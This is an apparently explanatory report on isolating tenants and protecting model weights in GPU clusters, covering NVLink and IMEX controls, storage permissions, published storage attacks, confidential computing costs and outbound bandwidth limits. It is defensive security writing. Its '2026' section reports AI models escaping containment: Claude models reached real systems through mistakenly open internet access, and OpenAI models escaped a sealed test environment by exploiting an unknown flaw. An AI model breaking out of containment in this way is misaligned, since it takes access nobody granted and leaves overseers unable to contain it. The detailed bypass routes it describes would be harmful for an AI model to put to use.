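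NVIDIA advises operators to do without this check on most bare-metal nodes. *GPU troubleshooting*, part of the manual for its communication library NCCL, tells them to disable ACS on PCIe switches because the detour through the CPU can slow transfers significantly or make them hang. Some systems let operators do this by switching off the IOMMU in firmware, while others require them to change each switch again after every reboot. The GPUDirect RDMA guide also requires the IOMMU to be off or to pass addresses through unchanged, because GPUDirect RDMA relies on every device using the same physical addresses.

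The operator gives up protection against faulty or compromised devices. A user's process still can't make the network card read unregistered memory, because the card checks its own records. But an attacker who took over the card's firmware could read any GPU memory exposed on the bus and, without the IOMMU, the node's main memory as well.

This is usually a reasonable trade on a bare-metal node with a single tenant. The tenant's own operating system controls the IOMMU, so the IOMMU would not restrain that tenant. A tenant who distrusts the cloud provider's DPU gives up more protection, because the DPU is also a device on the bus.

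#### Virtual machines and address translation services

With virtual machines, the hypervisor controls the IOMMU, so the check can restrain a tenant. If the hypervisor assigns two network cards on the same PCIe switch to different tenants, one tenant's card could reach the other tenant's GPU through the switch unless ACS is enabled. NVIDIA says virtual machines need ACS to function, and tells operators to recover the speed lost to ACS with address translation services (ATS).

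With ATS, the network card requests a translation from the IOMMU in advance and stores it. The card marks its later requests as already translated, and the PCIe switch can send those directly to the GPU. Unmarked requests still go up to the CPU. The IOMMU therefore checks an address once, and many transfers reuse the result.

Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference show that transfers between a GPU and a network card on the same switch ran at about 85 gigabits per second in a virtual machine without ATS and 390 with it. Bare metal reached about 390 with or without ATS. On hardware that supports ATS, operators no longer have to choose between speed and isolation, provided that they trust the network card. The PCIe switch can't verify the mark, so a card with compromised firmware could put it on any address.

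#### Different advice for Grace Blackwell

The advice to disable ACS no longer applies to all NVIDIA systems. According to NVIDIA's *Platform Software and Configuration*, the Grace CPU in the company's recent racks does not support ATS. The ConnectX-8 network card works around this limitation with a second PCIe connection, the Data Direct Interface, which gives it a direct route to the GPU.

NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Testing* requires a mix of ACS settings for this route, even on bare metal. On the PCIe bridge next to the Data Direct Interface, for example, the operator lets requests go directly to the GPU but turns on source validation, which rejects requests whose stated origin doesn't match the port they came from. NVIDIA also tells operators to remove an older software package that forces ACS off. A tuning script copied from an older cluster could disable this check and disrupt GPUDirect.

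The direct route is off by default for virtual functions, the slices of a network card that an operator can assign to virtual machines. The operator has to turn it on for each slice, so it can be limited to certain tenants.

### When the GPU starts the transfer

With GPUDirect RDMA alone, a program on the CPU still queues each transfer. *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL* (Hamidouche, Bachan et al., 2025) describes how NVIDIA removed this step in NCCL 2.28. NVIDIA designed the change for mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the model. The GPU computes each destination only during the calculation, and waiting for the CPU to send the data then adds delay.

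1. On the CPU, the program sets up a communicator, the group of GPUs that will exchange data. NCCL creates the queue pairs.
2. Each process registers a block of memory and receives the remote keys for every other member's block.
3. The CPU starts the program on the GPU.
4. A GPU thread writes a work request into GPU memory and then writes to the network card's doorbell register. The card reads the request and sends the data.

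The host can authorise only the first two steps. The kernel can refuse to open the network card's device file, and MTRDMA's quotas on queue pairs and memory regions should still work, because software on the CPU creates these objects. After that, code on the GPU chooses the destination, address and size of every transfer, and it can reach any member of the group. To isolate two GPUs from each other, an operator has to keep them out of the same group.

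Hamidouche and colleagues also offer a proxy version for network cards that a GPU can't control directly. The GPU writes a 64-byte description of each transfer into a queue in main memory, and a CPU thread passes it to the card. They list inspection and tracing on the host among the proxy version's advantages because these make debugging easier.

The proxy thread could also give an operator a record of every transfer's size and destination, which RDMA otherwise lacks. But it runs inside the tenant's program, and the tenant can switch to the direct version with an environment variable. Even on older cards that require the proxy, a tenant could install a modified copy of NCCL that records nothing. The proxy is therefore useful for finding mistakes in a cooperative tenant's job, but it is not an enforcement point.

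### Memory access over NVLink

NVLink does not need work requests. *NCCL EP* (2026) describes how a program obtains a pointer to another GPU's memory and uses it in ordinary load and store instructions. On an H100 GPU, NVLink carries 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, so one GPU could copy another's entire 80-gigabyte memory in about 0.18 seconds. The data does not pass through a network card, DPU or Ethernet switch, so BlueField Astra and the rules described earlier do not affect it.

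In racks such as the GB200 NVL72, GPUs can also access each other's memory over NVLink between nodes, each of which has its own operating system. NVIDIA describes the process in its guide to IMEX, the service that shares GPU memory across nodes.

1. A process on node A allocates GPU memory and obtains a handle, a reference that it can give to others. A's GPU driver assigns the memory an address on the NVLink network.
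2. The process sends the handle to a process on node B over an ordinary connection.
3. B's process gives the handle to its own GPU driver. IMEX, which has a privileged copy running on each node, fetches the details of the memory from A.
4. B's driver adds the memory to the page tables of B's GPU. Any load or store to that address now produces NVLink traffic to A's GPU.

IMEX is thus part of the control path. Once the entry is in the page tables, B's GPU can access A's memory repeatedly without contacting IMEX or either operating system. With RDMA, the receiving network card checks a key on every request, whereas over NVLink the driver on the requesting node sets up in advance which memory its GPU can reach.

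Operators can limit memory access over NVLink at the NVLink switches, in the IMEX service and, on Kubernetes clusters, through the compute domains created for each job.

#### NVLink partitions

A partition is a group of GPUs that can communicate over NVLink. The NVLink switches isolate partitions from each other in hardware, and each GPU belongs to only one partition at a time. NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* notes that all 72 GPUs in a GB200 NVL72 rack start in the same partition, so every GPU can communicate with every other unless the operator changes the partitioning.

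The software that controls partitions, including the fabric manager, runs on the NVLink switches, so a tenant with root access to a node cannot control it directly. Anyone with administrator access to the switches could use this software to put a victim's GPUs in the same partition as their own.

NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* describes how an administrator divides a rack in half by deleting the default partition, creating two new ones and assigning the 72 GPUs to them one by one. The administrator then resets the GPUs so that the nodes recognise the change. NVIDIA warns that altering partitions disrupts running jobs and recommends a maintenance window. Partitions suit a tenant who rents half a rack for months, but not a scheduler that starts new jobs every few minutes.

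NVIDIA also has a controller that automates NVLink partitioning for GB200 nodes. According to NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning*, a tenant creates a logical partition and assigns GPUs to it through an API, and the controller updates the switches to match. When a tenant gives up a machine, the controller removes the machine's GPUs from their partitions before making it available to another tenant, so the next tenant doesn't inherit the old access.

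By default, the controller compares the switches with its records about every 60 seconds. To save time, it checks a rack only every ten minutes if the rack's records have not changed. If an intruder altered a partition directly on a switch, the change could therefore last about ten minutes before the controller corrected it. The controller can authenticate to the switches with a certificate, but it uses the same one for every rack, so a stolen certificate and key could expose all the racks.

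#### IMEX domains and channels

Inside a partition, an IMEX domain limits which nodes can share memory. The operator gives the IMEX service on each node a list of the nodes in its domain. NVIDIA's *Deployment Models* describes domains that cover a whole rack, a partition or the nodes of one job.

Giving each job its own IMEX domain creates the smallest implicit trust zone. In NVIDIA's example for Slurm, a prolog script writes the list of the job's nodes and starts IMEX, and an epilog stops it. AWS's *Configure UltraServer instances* shows how to set up a similar prolog. NVIDIA's script first kills any IMEX service already running on the node, so starting a second job there would cut the first one off from IMEX. The script therefore suits clusters that run one job per node at a time.

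The IMEX services on different nodes also need a way to identify each other. NVIDIA's *IMEX Service Config Options* shows that authentication and encryption between them are off by default. The Slurm example gives each job its own port number to make accidental contact between jobs less likely, but this doesn't protect against an intruder, who can easily find the port. An operator can turn on certificates and accept only named services, which would be sensible where several tenants share a partition.

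IMEX channels separate users within a domain. Each channel is a device file, and the operator uses file permissions or cgroups to control who can open it. The GPU driver always picks the lowest-numbered channel the user can access. In an example from NVIDIA's *IMEX Channels*, an operator assigns channel 1 to one user and channel 2 to another but leaves channel 0 open to everyone. The driver picks channel 0 for both users, so they are not isolated from each other. Their programs continue to work, so neither user is likely to notice.

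The opposite mistake, giving a user different channels on different nodes, is easier to detect because attempts to share memory between those nodes fail with an error. NVIDIA recommends automating channel assignment, which the scheduler could do.

By default, if IMEX loses contact with another node, it waits indefinitely before clearing the memory shared with that node. A training job can therefore survive a brief network fault, but blocking a suspicious node's ordinary network connection may not end its access over NVLink. Setting a time limit would make IMEX clean up after a lost node, but could interrupt healthy jobs.

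#### Compute domains in Kubernetes

In Kubernetes, a compute domain handles these steps. Kubernetes' *ComputeDomains* describes the default setup, in which a controller starts a separate IMEX service on the nodes of each compute domain. A plugin on each node then puts an IMEX channel's device file into the job's containers. A container without the file can't import memory from another node. Kubernetes removes the domain when the job ends, according to NVIDIA's *Running AI Workloads on Rack-Scale Supercomputers*.

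An operator can instead keep one IMEX service running permanently on each node. In that mode, all compute domains that use the same IMEX domain share channel 0 by default, so the file doesn't separate one job from another. As of December 2026, Kubernetes has an alpha feature that gives each job its own channels in this mode. An operator with more than one tenant should use the default mode or test this feature carefully before relying on it.

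#### The four questions applied to NVLink

| | NVLink partition | IMEX domain and channel | Compute domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can traffic bypass it? | Not over NVLink, but other networks remain open | Yes, once the GPU's page tables contain the address | Yes, for the same reason |
| Who could tamper with it? | Administrators of the switches or the controller | Anyone with root access to the node | The same, and anyone who controls Kubernetes |
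| What can it tell apart? | GPUs | Nodes and users | Jobs, unless they share a channel |
| Can it end access already in use? | Yes, but the change disrupts jobs and requires GPU resets | When the process exits or IMEX clears the shared memory | When Kubernetes stops the job |

NVIDIA suggests that the scheduler and IMEX often provide enough isolation without separate partitions. That is plausible for users who run in containers or without administrator rights, since they can't change the device files or replace the GPU driver. It is much less plausible for bare-metal tenants. A tenant with root access can create any channel file and edit the list of nodes, and one who modified the GPU driver might be able to add another tenant's memory to the page tables without using IMEX. Bare-metal tenants who share a rack should therefore be in different partitions.

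None of these controls can give one job read-only access to another's memory or record which addresses a job has read. If an operator needs either, the jobs have to exchange data over a network where a DPU or switch can examine it.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects data from the machine's operator. The CPU encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host's operating system do not have. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that a GPU can join this protected area only when paired with a CPU that supports confidential computing. The tenant verifies both the CPU and the GPU through attestation before sending them any data.

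The amount of traffic that NVIDIA encrypts has grown with each generation.

| GPU generation | Between CPU and GPU | Between GPUs over NVLink |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one GPU | Encrypted | Not used |
| Hopper, eight GPUs | Encrypted | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell B200, eight GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin, rack of 72 GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted |

In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, NVIDIA leaves NVLink unencrypted to improve performance and has the tenant attest the NVLink switches as well as the GPUs. Blackwell has dedicated encryption hardware, but the software came later. Version 580 of NVIDIA's driver supported only one B200 per virtual machine, and a user in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* reported that eight worked with version 590. VentureBeat describes the Vera Rubin rack as the first to extend the protection across all of a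 rack's CPUs, GPUs and NVLink connections.

#### The measured cost

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work on a server with eight B200 GPUs, with confidential computing on and off. Calculations on the GPU took about the same time in both cases. The delays came from moving data and sending commands.

Encryption reduced NVLink bandwidth by 11 to 18% for direct copies between GPUs and raised the delay of a small write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid report a loss of about 10% for an all-reduce, but the speeds they list differ by 16%: 185 gigabytes per second without encryption and 156 with it.

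A training step for a model with 41 billion parameters took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95 seconds, an increase of 13%. The slowdown was 24% with 8-bit numbers and 11% for a mixture-of-experts model of similar size. Asad and Grunseid attribute all of these slowdowns to encrypted traffic between the GPUs, so better software is unlikely to remove them.

The slowdown was smaller when running a trained model. In a well-tuned system that produced long answers, throughput fell by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. It fell by about 14% for short answers of 256 tokens, because the GPUs exchange more data while processing a prompt than while generating the answer.

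The slowdown was much larger with poorly suited software. On a single GPU, an unmodified serving program lost 34 to 39% of its throughput because it had to wait for each result to reach the CPU, a transfer that normally happens in the background. A patch brought the loss below 1% in tests on another model. Each command to the GPU also took about 12 microseconds longer. In a test that sent 181 commands per step, a step took 2.4 times as long with the protection on, but only 4% longer when the program combined the commands into a single recorded sequence.

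#### No GPUDirect RDMA

These tests used a single server, so they leave out the slowdown in transfers between nodes, which may be the largest slowdown for a training cluster. Confidential computing blocks GPUDirect RDMA, so data for another node has to go from the GPU to its node's CPU, across the network to the other node's CPU, and then to the second GPU.

Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second for large encrypted copies between a GPU and main memory, compared with the 50 gigabytes per second that a 400-gigabit link carries. The encryption runs on one processor core per GPU, and adding threads did not make it faster. Asad and Grunseid did not test transfers between nodes, but these figures suggest that a job depending heavily on the back-end network would slow by far more than 13%.

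The detour brings the data back into main memory, where software could examine it. Only the tenant can run that software, because the operator can't read inside the protected virtual machine. The tenant also has to encrypt the data again before sending it to the other node, or the protection will end at the network card.

The likely solution is a standard called TDISP, which lets a virtual machine admit a device such as a network card into its protected area. The GPU and the card could then exchange encrypted data directly. Asad and Grunseid say hardware and driver support was not yet available for their system. NVIDIA advertises confidential computing for the full Vera Rubin rack, but encryption on every link does not by itself show that the direct route works, so buyers should ask for a test of GPUDirect RDMA with the protection on.

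#### Secrecy is not authorisation

As with PSP, encryption does not decide which users or jobs should have access. Two jobs inside the same protected virtual machine share its kernel and GPUs, and encryption does not prevent one from reading the other's memory. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its container software require all the GPUs on a host to go to a single virtual machine when a tenant uses more than one GPU, so the area in which encryption does not separate jobs can include every GPU on the host. NVLink encryption has the same limit, because a GPU in the encrypted exchange can still use any memory that its page tables map.

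Attestation comes closer to authorisation because its result can inform a decision. A tenant might keep a model's weights encrypted and have a separate service release the key only to a virtual machine that has started approved software. In SP 800-207's terms, that service would act as a policy engine for the weights. But attestation identifies software and hardware, so the service would need another source to find out which user had started the job. The service also can't take the key back, so if the job later behaves suspiciously, someone has to stop the virtual machine.

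The protection can also make suspicious behaviour harder to detect. NVIDIA's Argus service, which finds running programs by reading the host's memory from a DPU, would get only encrypted data. NVIDIA disables detailed profiling of GPU programs in this mode so that the profiler can't leak secrets. An operator who rents out confidential machines has to rely on the scheduler's records and network traffic, or on reports from monitoring software the tenant agrees to run.

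Outsiders also have limited means to verify the protection itself. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA publishes too little about the design for others to judge easily whether it meets its goals or would withstand attacks. They could not test the multi-GPU features because these were unavailable on their system. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed. Tenants who use encrypted NVLink to keep data from a cloud provider therefore depend largely on NVIDIA's assurances.

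## Storage gateways and other points where data enters and leaves

A program that reads from storage usually names a file, whereas a GPU that reads memory over NVLink supplies only an address. That file has an owner and a list of people who may use it, and the program has to open it before reading or writing. An operator can therefore let a training job read a dataset but not change it, which none of the NVLink controls can do.

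Storage requests also arrive much less often than packets. A job may spend seconds or minutes reading one large file, so a 35-microsecond check makes little difference. In SP 800-223, Guo and colleagues point out that research groups often need different parts of the same data and that their needs may change during an experiment. Permissions therefore have to be detailed and easy to update. File names, sizes and dates can also reveal sensitive information, so an operator may need to restrict who can list a directory as well as who can open its files.

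### A checkpoint on a parallel file system

Training jobs regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights and the other data needed to restart the job. Large clusters often keep checkpoints on a parallel file system such as Lustre or IBM's GPFS, which spreads each file over many disks. In Lustre, metadata servers store the files' names, permissions and locations, and separate data servers store the contents.

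Suppose a job resumes from a 1-terabyte checkpoint on Lustre.

1. A process asks its node's kernel to open the file. The file system's client, a kernel module, sends the request to a metadata server along with the user's ID number.
2. The metadata server compares the ID with the file's permissions. If they allow access, it returns the file's layout, a list of the data servers and the piece of the file that each one holds.
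3. The client requests the pieces from the data servers, which send them in parallel, often over RDMA.
4. The kernel passes the data to the process.

The metadata server checks permission when the process opens the file, and later reads go to the data servers. If an administrator removes the user's permission during the job, a process that already has the file open can usually keep reading it.

The user ID is a more serious weakness, because the node supplies it. Guo and colleagues explain that most of these file systems leave access control to the operating system of the node that mounts them (attaches them as if they were a local disk), so a rogue machine that can mount the file system has complete control of its data. Someone with root access to node 12 can switch to the user ID of the checkpoint's owner, and the metadata server will return the layout. Many operators configure the server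 to treat root as an ordinary user, but this doesn't help, because root can switch to any other user ID before sending the request. The unmodified Slingshot driver had the same weakness with containers.

#### Kerberos

With Kerberos, a widely used login system, the file server no longer has to trust the node to identify the user. A central server checks the user's password or other proof of identity and issues an encrypted ticket that expires. The file server verifies the ticket before it accepts a request in that user's name. An intruder with root on node 12 cannot create a ticket for someone who has never used that node.

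The intruder can still steal tickets from users whose jobs are running there. Tickets often last less than a day, but a job may wait in a queue for two days and then run for weeks, so the scheduler has to store each user's ticket, renew it and deliver it to the job's nodes. This adds work and gives an attacker another place to look for tickets, but each renewal lets the decision point refuse a user who has lost permission.

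#### Tenant mappings

Lustre also lets an operator group nodes by network address and translate the user IDs they send. For example, the server could turn user 1000 into user 501000 on requests from tenant A's nodes and into user 601000 on requests from tenant B's. A tenant with root access can claim any ID, but the server translates it into one of that tenant's own. The operator can also confine each group to one directory.

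This suits bare-metal clusters better than Kerberos alone, because it doesn't require the operator to trust anything on the tenant's nodes. But it depends on the network to stop a tenant from using another tenant's address, so the operator also needs the partition or port checks described earlier. It also doesn't separate users within a tenant, since an intruder with root on one node can impersonate any of that tenant's users.

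With both methods, a tenant with root could modify the client to skip the metadata server if the data servers accept any request for a valid piece of a file. To prevent this, the metadata server could sign a short-lived permission for each file, which the data servers would verify before sending any data.

### Signed requests to an object store

Object stores already work much like this. Programs fetch each object (in effect, a file) with a web request instead of mounting a file system. Many products use the interface of Amazon's S3 service, which handles a read as follows.

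1. When the job starts, it obtains a temporary credential from a credential service, which checks the job's identity. The credential includes a secret key and an expiry time.
2. For each request, the program uses the secret key to compute a signature over the action, the object's name and the current time. It sends the signature but keeps the key.
3. The gateway in front of the store verifies the signature and the expiry time. It then checks whether the policy allows this credential to perform this action on this object.
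4. If the policy allows it, the gateway returns the object or the range of bytes that the program requested.

An intruder with root can steal the credential from the node but cannot turn it into another user's. The operator can also make a stolen credential harder to use elsewhere. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes rejecting requests for sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials. Anthropic also requires privileged accounts in its cloud systems to reauthenticate every hour.

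At 100 gigabits per second, a node can read 45 terabytes in an hour, so an attacker could steal a lot of data before a one-hour credential expires. The gateway therefore needs to check the current policy on every request, so that an administrator can revoke the credential early.

Request size also affects how quickly a gateway can cut off a revoked job. S3 checks the credential's expiry time when a download begins and lets the download finish even if the credential expires partway through. If the gateway requires programs to fetch a 1-terabyte checkpoint in 1-gigabyte pieces, it makes 1,000 checks. Each piece takes 80 milliseconds at 100 gigabits per second, so a revoked job would receive little more than the pieces already in transit. A 35-microsecond check would add less than 0.05% to each piece's transfer time.

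The storage designs divide the zero-trust roles differently.

| Design | Policy engine | Policy administrator | Enforcement point | What root on one node can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system that accepts the node's user IDs | File permissions on the metadata server | Metadata server, which gives out layouts | Mainly the node's operating system | Every user's files |
| The same with Kerberos | Kerberos server and file permissions | Kerberos server, which issues tickets | Metadata server | Files of users with tickets on the node |
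| The same with tenant mappings | Mapping table and file permissions | Software that updates the mapping table | File servers | Files of the same tenant |
| Object store | Credential service and gateway's policy | Credential service | Gateway | Objects open to credentials on the node |

### Faster paths to storage

A GPU may sit idle while waiting for data, so vendors have developed ways to remove software and extra copies from the path between storage and GPU memory. How this affects access control depends on whether storage software still handles each request.

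| Path | Check on the control path | What the data path can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| NVMe over Fabrics | The storage server authenticates the connection and limits it to certain volumes | The node can read or write any block on those volumes |
| GPUDirect Storage | The kernel and file system check permission when a process opens the file | Data goes directly to the GPU, but the kernel still handles each request |
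| Object storage over RDMA | The gateway checks a signed request for each object or range | The storage server can read or write the client's buffer until the client withdraws its key |
| Storage access started by the GPU | The host sets up the drive's command queues | GPU code can read or write any block those queues can reach |

GPUDirect Storage changes access control least. A program still opens the file in the usual way, so the kernel can refuse to open it and log later reads. But GPUDirect Storage removes the copy in main memory, so host software can no longer inspect the contents on their way to the GPU.

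The gateway can also check each request when object storage uses RDMA. The client sends its signed request over an ordinary connection, along with the address and remote key of a buffer, and the storage server writes the object into that buffer by RDMA. Because the server starts the transfer, the client does not need a key to the server's memory, and the gateway can still refuse the next request.

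Storage requests that the GPU issues itself offer the fewest places for a check. A research system called BaM puts a drive's command queues in GPU memory, so threads on the GPU can request data without involving the CPU. The commands refer to numbered blocks rather than files, and no file system examines them. File permissions would therefore no longer separate tenants, so an operator would have to give each tenant a separate drive or volume.

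#### Reads and writes in NVMe over Fabrics

NVMe is the standard protocol for controlling solid-state drives, and NVMe over Fabrics sends its commands across a network. *NeVerMore* describes how the protocol works over RDMA. To read data, a node sends a command with the block address and the location of a buffer in its memory. The storage server reads the drive, writes the data into the buffer by RDMA and sends a completion message. To write a large amount of data, the node sends a similar command and the server fetches the data from the node's memory. For small writes, usually under 4,096 bytes, the data travels inside the command.

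The storage server can cut off a node by closing the connection, because the node never needs direct access to the server's memory. But the server cannot enforce file permissions, because it receives only block numbers. The file system on the node translates names into blocks and checks who may open each file, so an intruder with root access on the node can bypass those checks and read the whole volume.

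### What NeVerMore found

*NeVerMore* tested seven attacks on two common implementations of NVMe over Fabrics, one in the Linux kernel and one in SPDK, a storage library that runs outside the kernel. Several of the attacks rely on the weakness described earlier, which lets an ordinary user insert packets into another program's RDMA connection on the same network card.

The most serious attack let a user without administrator rights overwrite blocks on a remote drive, bypassing the file system's permissions. Another changed the data a node received while leaving the drive untouched. On a training cluster, this kind of attack could alter a dataset or checkpoint as it loads, and a later inspection of the drive would find nothing wrong. The job should detect the change if it checks the loaded data against a separately stored checksum. Other attacks disconnected nodes from their storage or stopped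 them from reconnecting.

The NVMe over Fabrics authentication protocol covers the connection rather than individual requests, and the standard relies on IPsec to protect the traffic. With IPsec on, only one of the seven attacks still worked from another machine, but six worked for a user on the same machine.

The Linux implementation resisted one group of attacks better than SPDK did. Linux exposed memory to the remote side only during a transfer, then invalidated the key for that memory. SPDK registered its memory once and reused the key, which is faster but gives an attacker a fixed target.

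#### Repairs

*NeVerMore* proposes that each command carry an authentication code, with a separate code for the data. The receiver would have to withdraw remote access to the buffer before checking the data, or an attacker could change the data after the check. Such codes can't protect one-sided reads, which bypass software on the machine that holds the data.

The researchers reported the weaknesses to the card makers Mellanox (now part of NVIDIA), Broadcom and Intel, and to the NVMe working group. Linux has since added the authentication protocol, as well as TLS encryption for NVMe over Fabrics connections that use TCP. Neither authenticates individual requests sent over RDMA, and InfiniBand and RoCE packets still lack the sender's queue pair number. An operator should therefore ask its suppliers which weaknesses their current drivers and firmware fix.

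In one attack, a local user opens so many RDMA connections that other programs can't open any. Linux already had a remedy, the same kernel cap that MTRDMA uses, but the researchers found that few administrators knew about it.

Operators who can't give each node to one user at a time can move the storage connection to a DPU, so users no longer share a card's RDMA driver with the storage software.

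### SNAP and Vault on the DPU

NVIDIA's SNAP software presents network storage to the host as a local drive. The host uses its standard storage driver, and the DPU turns each request into network traffic. The tenant never receives the credentials for the storage server, and the operator can change or disconnect the volume without the host's cooperation.

A drive emulated in this way normally receives block numbers, which are enough to separate volumes but not files. NVIDIA's Vault adds file-level control. According to NVIDIA, it handles a request as follows.

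1. A process on the host tries to open, read or write a file.
2. SNAP redirects the request through the DPU.
3. Argus, the monitoring service that reads the host's memory, identifies the process that made the request.
4. Vault compares the process, the file and the action with its policy, and allows or blocks the request.

Vault therefore acts as a policy engine and an enforcement point. An operator could let a training program read a dataset but block a command shell on the same node from opening it. NVIDIA says Vault can also restrict which programs run, stop a process from creating files and block attempts to steal a model. NVIDIA also claims that its security software enforces file and network policies at up to 800 gigabits per second, and that Vault's policies hold even if an attacker takes over the host, the applications or the storage system. It gives no test results for Vault.

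The claim about a compromised host is plausible for rules that apply to the whole node, but doubtful for rules that apply to a particular process. An intruder with root can't remove a rule that stops the whole node from opening a file, because the rule is on the DPU. With a rule for a particular process, the intruder could mislead Argus or insert code into the approved training program, and Vault might then allow the request.

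Vault also has to be on the only route to the data. The storage servers should accept connections only from the DPUs, because otherwise a tenant with root could bypass the DPU by using one of the node's other network cards. The host may also keep recently read data in main memory, where another process with root access could copy it without sending a new request.

### Traffic in and out of the cluster

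Guo and colleagues describe data transfer nodes as the usual route for moving large files in and out of a supercomputer. Operators often leave out the firewall that all traffic would otherwise pass through, because it would slow the transfers, and instead use a separate network area with simpler checks, called a Science DMZ. The fastest exit from the cluster may therefore have less inspection than the login servers. Some data transfer nodes also let outside computers mount the cluster's file systems, although Guo and colleagues warn against mounting them outside their security boundary.

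Incoming data is also a risk, because users download programs and datasets that may contain malicious code, which then runs in a job with the user's rights. An operator can require downloads to come from an internal server that holds approved copies. Compute nodes then don't need internet access, and without it, an attacker who controls one will find it harder to send data out.

### Limits on outbound bandwidth

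Model weights are unusually large for something so valuable, and an operator can use this to protect them. A 1-terabyte checkpoint contains 8 trillion bits. The time to copy it out is its size divided by the speed of the exit:

8 trillion bits ÷ 100 billion bits per second = 80 seconds.

| Outbound limit for the whole cluster | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100 Gb/s | 80 seconds |
| 10 Gb/s | 13 minutes |
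| 1 Gb/s | 2.2 hours |
| 100 Mb/s | 22 hours |
| 10 Mb/s | 9.3 days |

The limit works even if the whole interior is one implicit trust zone. An intruder with root on every node could collect the weights in seconds but would still have to send them through the slow exit. The gateway does not have to recognise the weights, so encrypting or disguising them doesn't get them out any faster. The gateway must run on equipment that the intruder can't reconfigure, with different administrator credentials from the nodes.

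The limit must apply to the cluster's total traffic. If 1,000 nodes could each send 10 megabits per second, together they could send 10 gigabits per second and copy the checkpoint in 13 minutes. The limit must also cover every exit, including backups and the management network. A 1-gigabit management port with a route to the internet could carry the checkpoint out in 2.2 hours, even though it is slow compared with a training network.

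An attacker can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts a 1-terabyte file to 250 gigabytes, which takes 2.3 days to send at 10 megabits per second. The compressed model may perform slightly worse but could still be valuable.

Legitimate traffic determines how low the limit on outgoing traffic can go. A training cluster may need to send out little more than logs, but a cluster that answers users' questions has to send out the answers. If those came to 1 terabyte a day, the limit would have to average at least 93 megabits per second. An attacker who used all of that bandwidth could steal the checkpoint in a day, but users would stop receiving answers and staff would soon notice. An attacker who used a tenth of it would need about ten days and would be harder to detect.

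A 9-day delay helps only if the operator examines the traffic and notices the theft before the transfer finishes. The limit also does little to protect small secrets, since a 1-megabyte file of source code or passwords takes less than a second to send at 10 megabits per second.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published outlines of how they protect model weights. They withhold many details to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can judge the designs but not how well the companies have implemented them.

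Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, from May 2025, describes "preliminary" limits on outbound bandwidth. Anthropic intended to lower them until even an attacker who had compromised much of the company's systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights without detection. In a longer report on the same measures, Anthropic says that setting the limits forced its staff to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which also helped them detect attacks. It does not publish the limits.

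Anthropic also controls who can read the weights in storage. An employee who needs access has to authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. By February 2026 the company had controls to stop anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security boundary. A bandwidth limit could miss this kind of transfer, because a copy between two accounts at the same cloud provider might never pass through the company's network exit.

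OpenAI's published controls restrict where traffic can go rather than how fast it moves. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a research environment that blocks outbound traffic except to a list of approved destinations. The environment reaches the storage that holds weights over private connections, which keeps the list short. Access to that storage requires approval from several people, and permissions expire unless someone renews them. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had disconnected parts of its infrastructure from outside networks.

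A list of approved destinations stops a program from sending data to any other server, even slowly, but an attacker who controls an approved destination could still receive the weights. A bandwidth limit would slow that transfer.

#### Changes in 2026

In summer 2026, AI models got past restrictions on internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models reached real computer systems during security tests because an outside company had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic says it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic also refers to an OpenAI disclosure that models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed test environment.

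In a wider security effort that began in April, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating, and reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold weights. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports similar changes. OpenAI designed its new network controls so that an attacker who compromises one job or supporting service does not automatically gain access to the internet or to other internal networks.

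The next step would be to keep weights on a network with no outside connection. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records doubts in May 2026 that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October the company had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to use isolated environments in the near future for some systems that answer users' requests. The prototypes did not include matching physical security, without which someone could still carry the weights out on a drive.

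### Misuse by authorised readers

Storage controls and bandwidth limits do not stop an authorised reader from misusing data inside the cluster. Guo and colleagues list mishandling by legitimate users among the threats to stored data. A researcher with permission to read a medical dataset could copy it into a directory with looser permissions or use it to train an unapproved model. A hijacked program with the same permission could pass the data to another job over RDMA or NVLink, where the storage gateway would not detect it.

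The scheduler identifies each job, so an operator can put a job that reads sensitive weights in its own network partition, give it whole nodes and let it write only to its own project's storage. The job's code can still alter the weights, fine-tune them for a forbidden purpose or save a damaged checkpoint under the correct name, all with requests that the storage policy allows.
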